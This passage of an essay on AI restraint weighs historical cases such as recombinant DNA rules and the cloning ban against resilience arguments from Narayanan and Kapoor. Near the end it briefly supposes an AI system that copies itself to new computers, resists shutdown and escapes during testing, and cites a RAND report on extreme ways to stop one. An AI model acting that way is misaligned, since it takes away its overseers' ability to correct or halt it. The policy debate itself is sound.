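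Discipline weakened once a valuable product was in sight. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, competing to clone insulin genes, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet approved, and later destroyed the results. The next year a new company, Genentech, and its academic partners won the race to make human insulin in bacteria. They used artificial genes, which the rules restricted much less than natural human ones. A Harvard team working with a natural gene had to take its experiment to a British military laboratory to meet the safety requirements.

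AI in 2026 looks more like biology in 1978 than in 1974, because the leading companies already have customers and investors, and no agency can stop them by withdrawing a grant. But inspectors would find frontier AI training easier to detect than early genetic engineering, since it usually takes a building full of rare chips, while joining pieces of DNA took only a laboratory bench.

Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. After British scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning people, although the United States never passed a federal ban. As far as anyone knows, nobody has produced a cloned child, even though fertility clinics in many countries were equipped to try and hardly anyone was inspecting them.

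But countries gave up very little by not cloning people. Dolly was the only lamb to result from 277 attempts, so the danger to a child was obvious, and infertile couples had better options. No country expected cloning to bring it wealth or military power. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a similar taboo by editing the genes of babies, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A rule can survive a violation if most people continue to support it and one violation doesn't do irreparable damage. A rule against superintelligence would have that support only if voters and leaders shared the fear behind it, and a single violation might do irreparable damage.

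### Building resilience instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose most efforts to keep powerful AI from spreading. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adapt slowly. They doubt that governments could confine the technology for long, since the knowledge is widespread and the cost of building a model of a given capability keeps falling. They also argue that trying to confine it would concentrate AI in a few companies, where a single failure or theft could do more harm.

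Some people who doubt that restraint can hold would rather make society better able to withstand accidents and misuse of AI. Software companies can use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus. Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers help people discover problems early. These measures need no agreement with China, and most would be useful even if AI turned out to be less dangerous than its critics fear.

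Supporters of restraint can reply that resilience works only if society survives the first serious failure and can learn from it. That is likely with fraud and most cyberattacks, but not with an AI system that copies itself to new computers and resists attempts to shut it down. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered stopping such a system with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions or by shutting down the global internet. He doubts even these measures would be enough.

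Building defenses also takes time. An engineer may repair a website in an afternoon, but a water utility can take years to replace old control systems. A slowdown would give the utility more time, so people who favor resilience also have some reason to want slower progress.

How much reason there is depends on how quickly AI becomes dangerous in practice. METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, which fits poorly with a gradual change over decades. But METR measured progress inside a company, while Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about how slowly everyone else puts AI to use. Still, an AI system that escaped during testing could do harm before other organizations adopted it.

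Governments could do some of this work without settling the disagreement. Barnett also recommends incident reports and whistleblower protection, because officials cannot restrain a danger they don't know about. He would disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about who may own AI chips. Moving the chips into a few large data centers would make a future pause easier to enforce, but it would also concentrate power, which Narayanan and Kapoor want to avoid.
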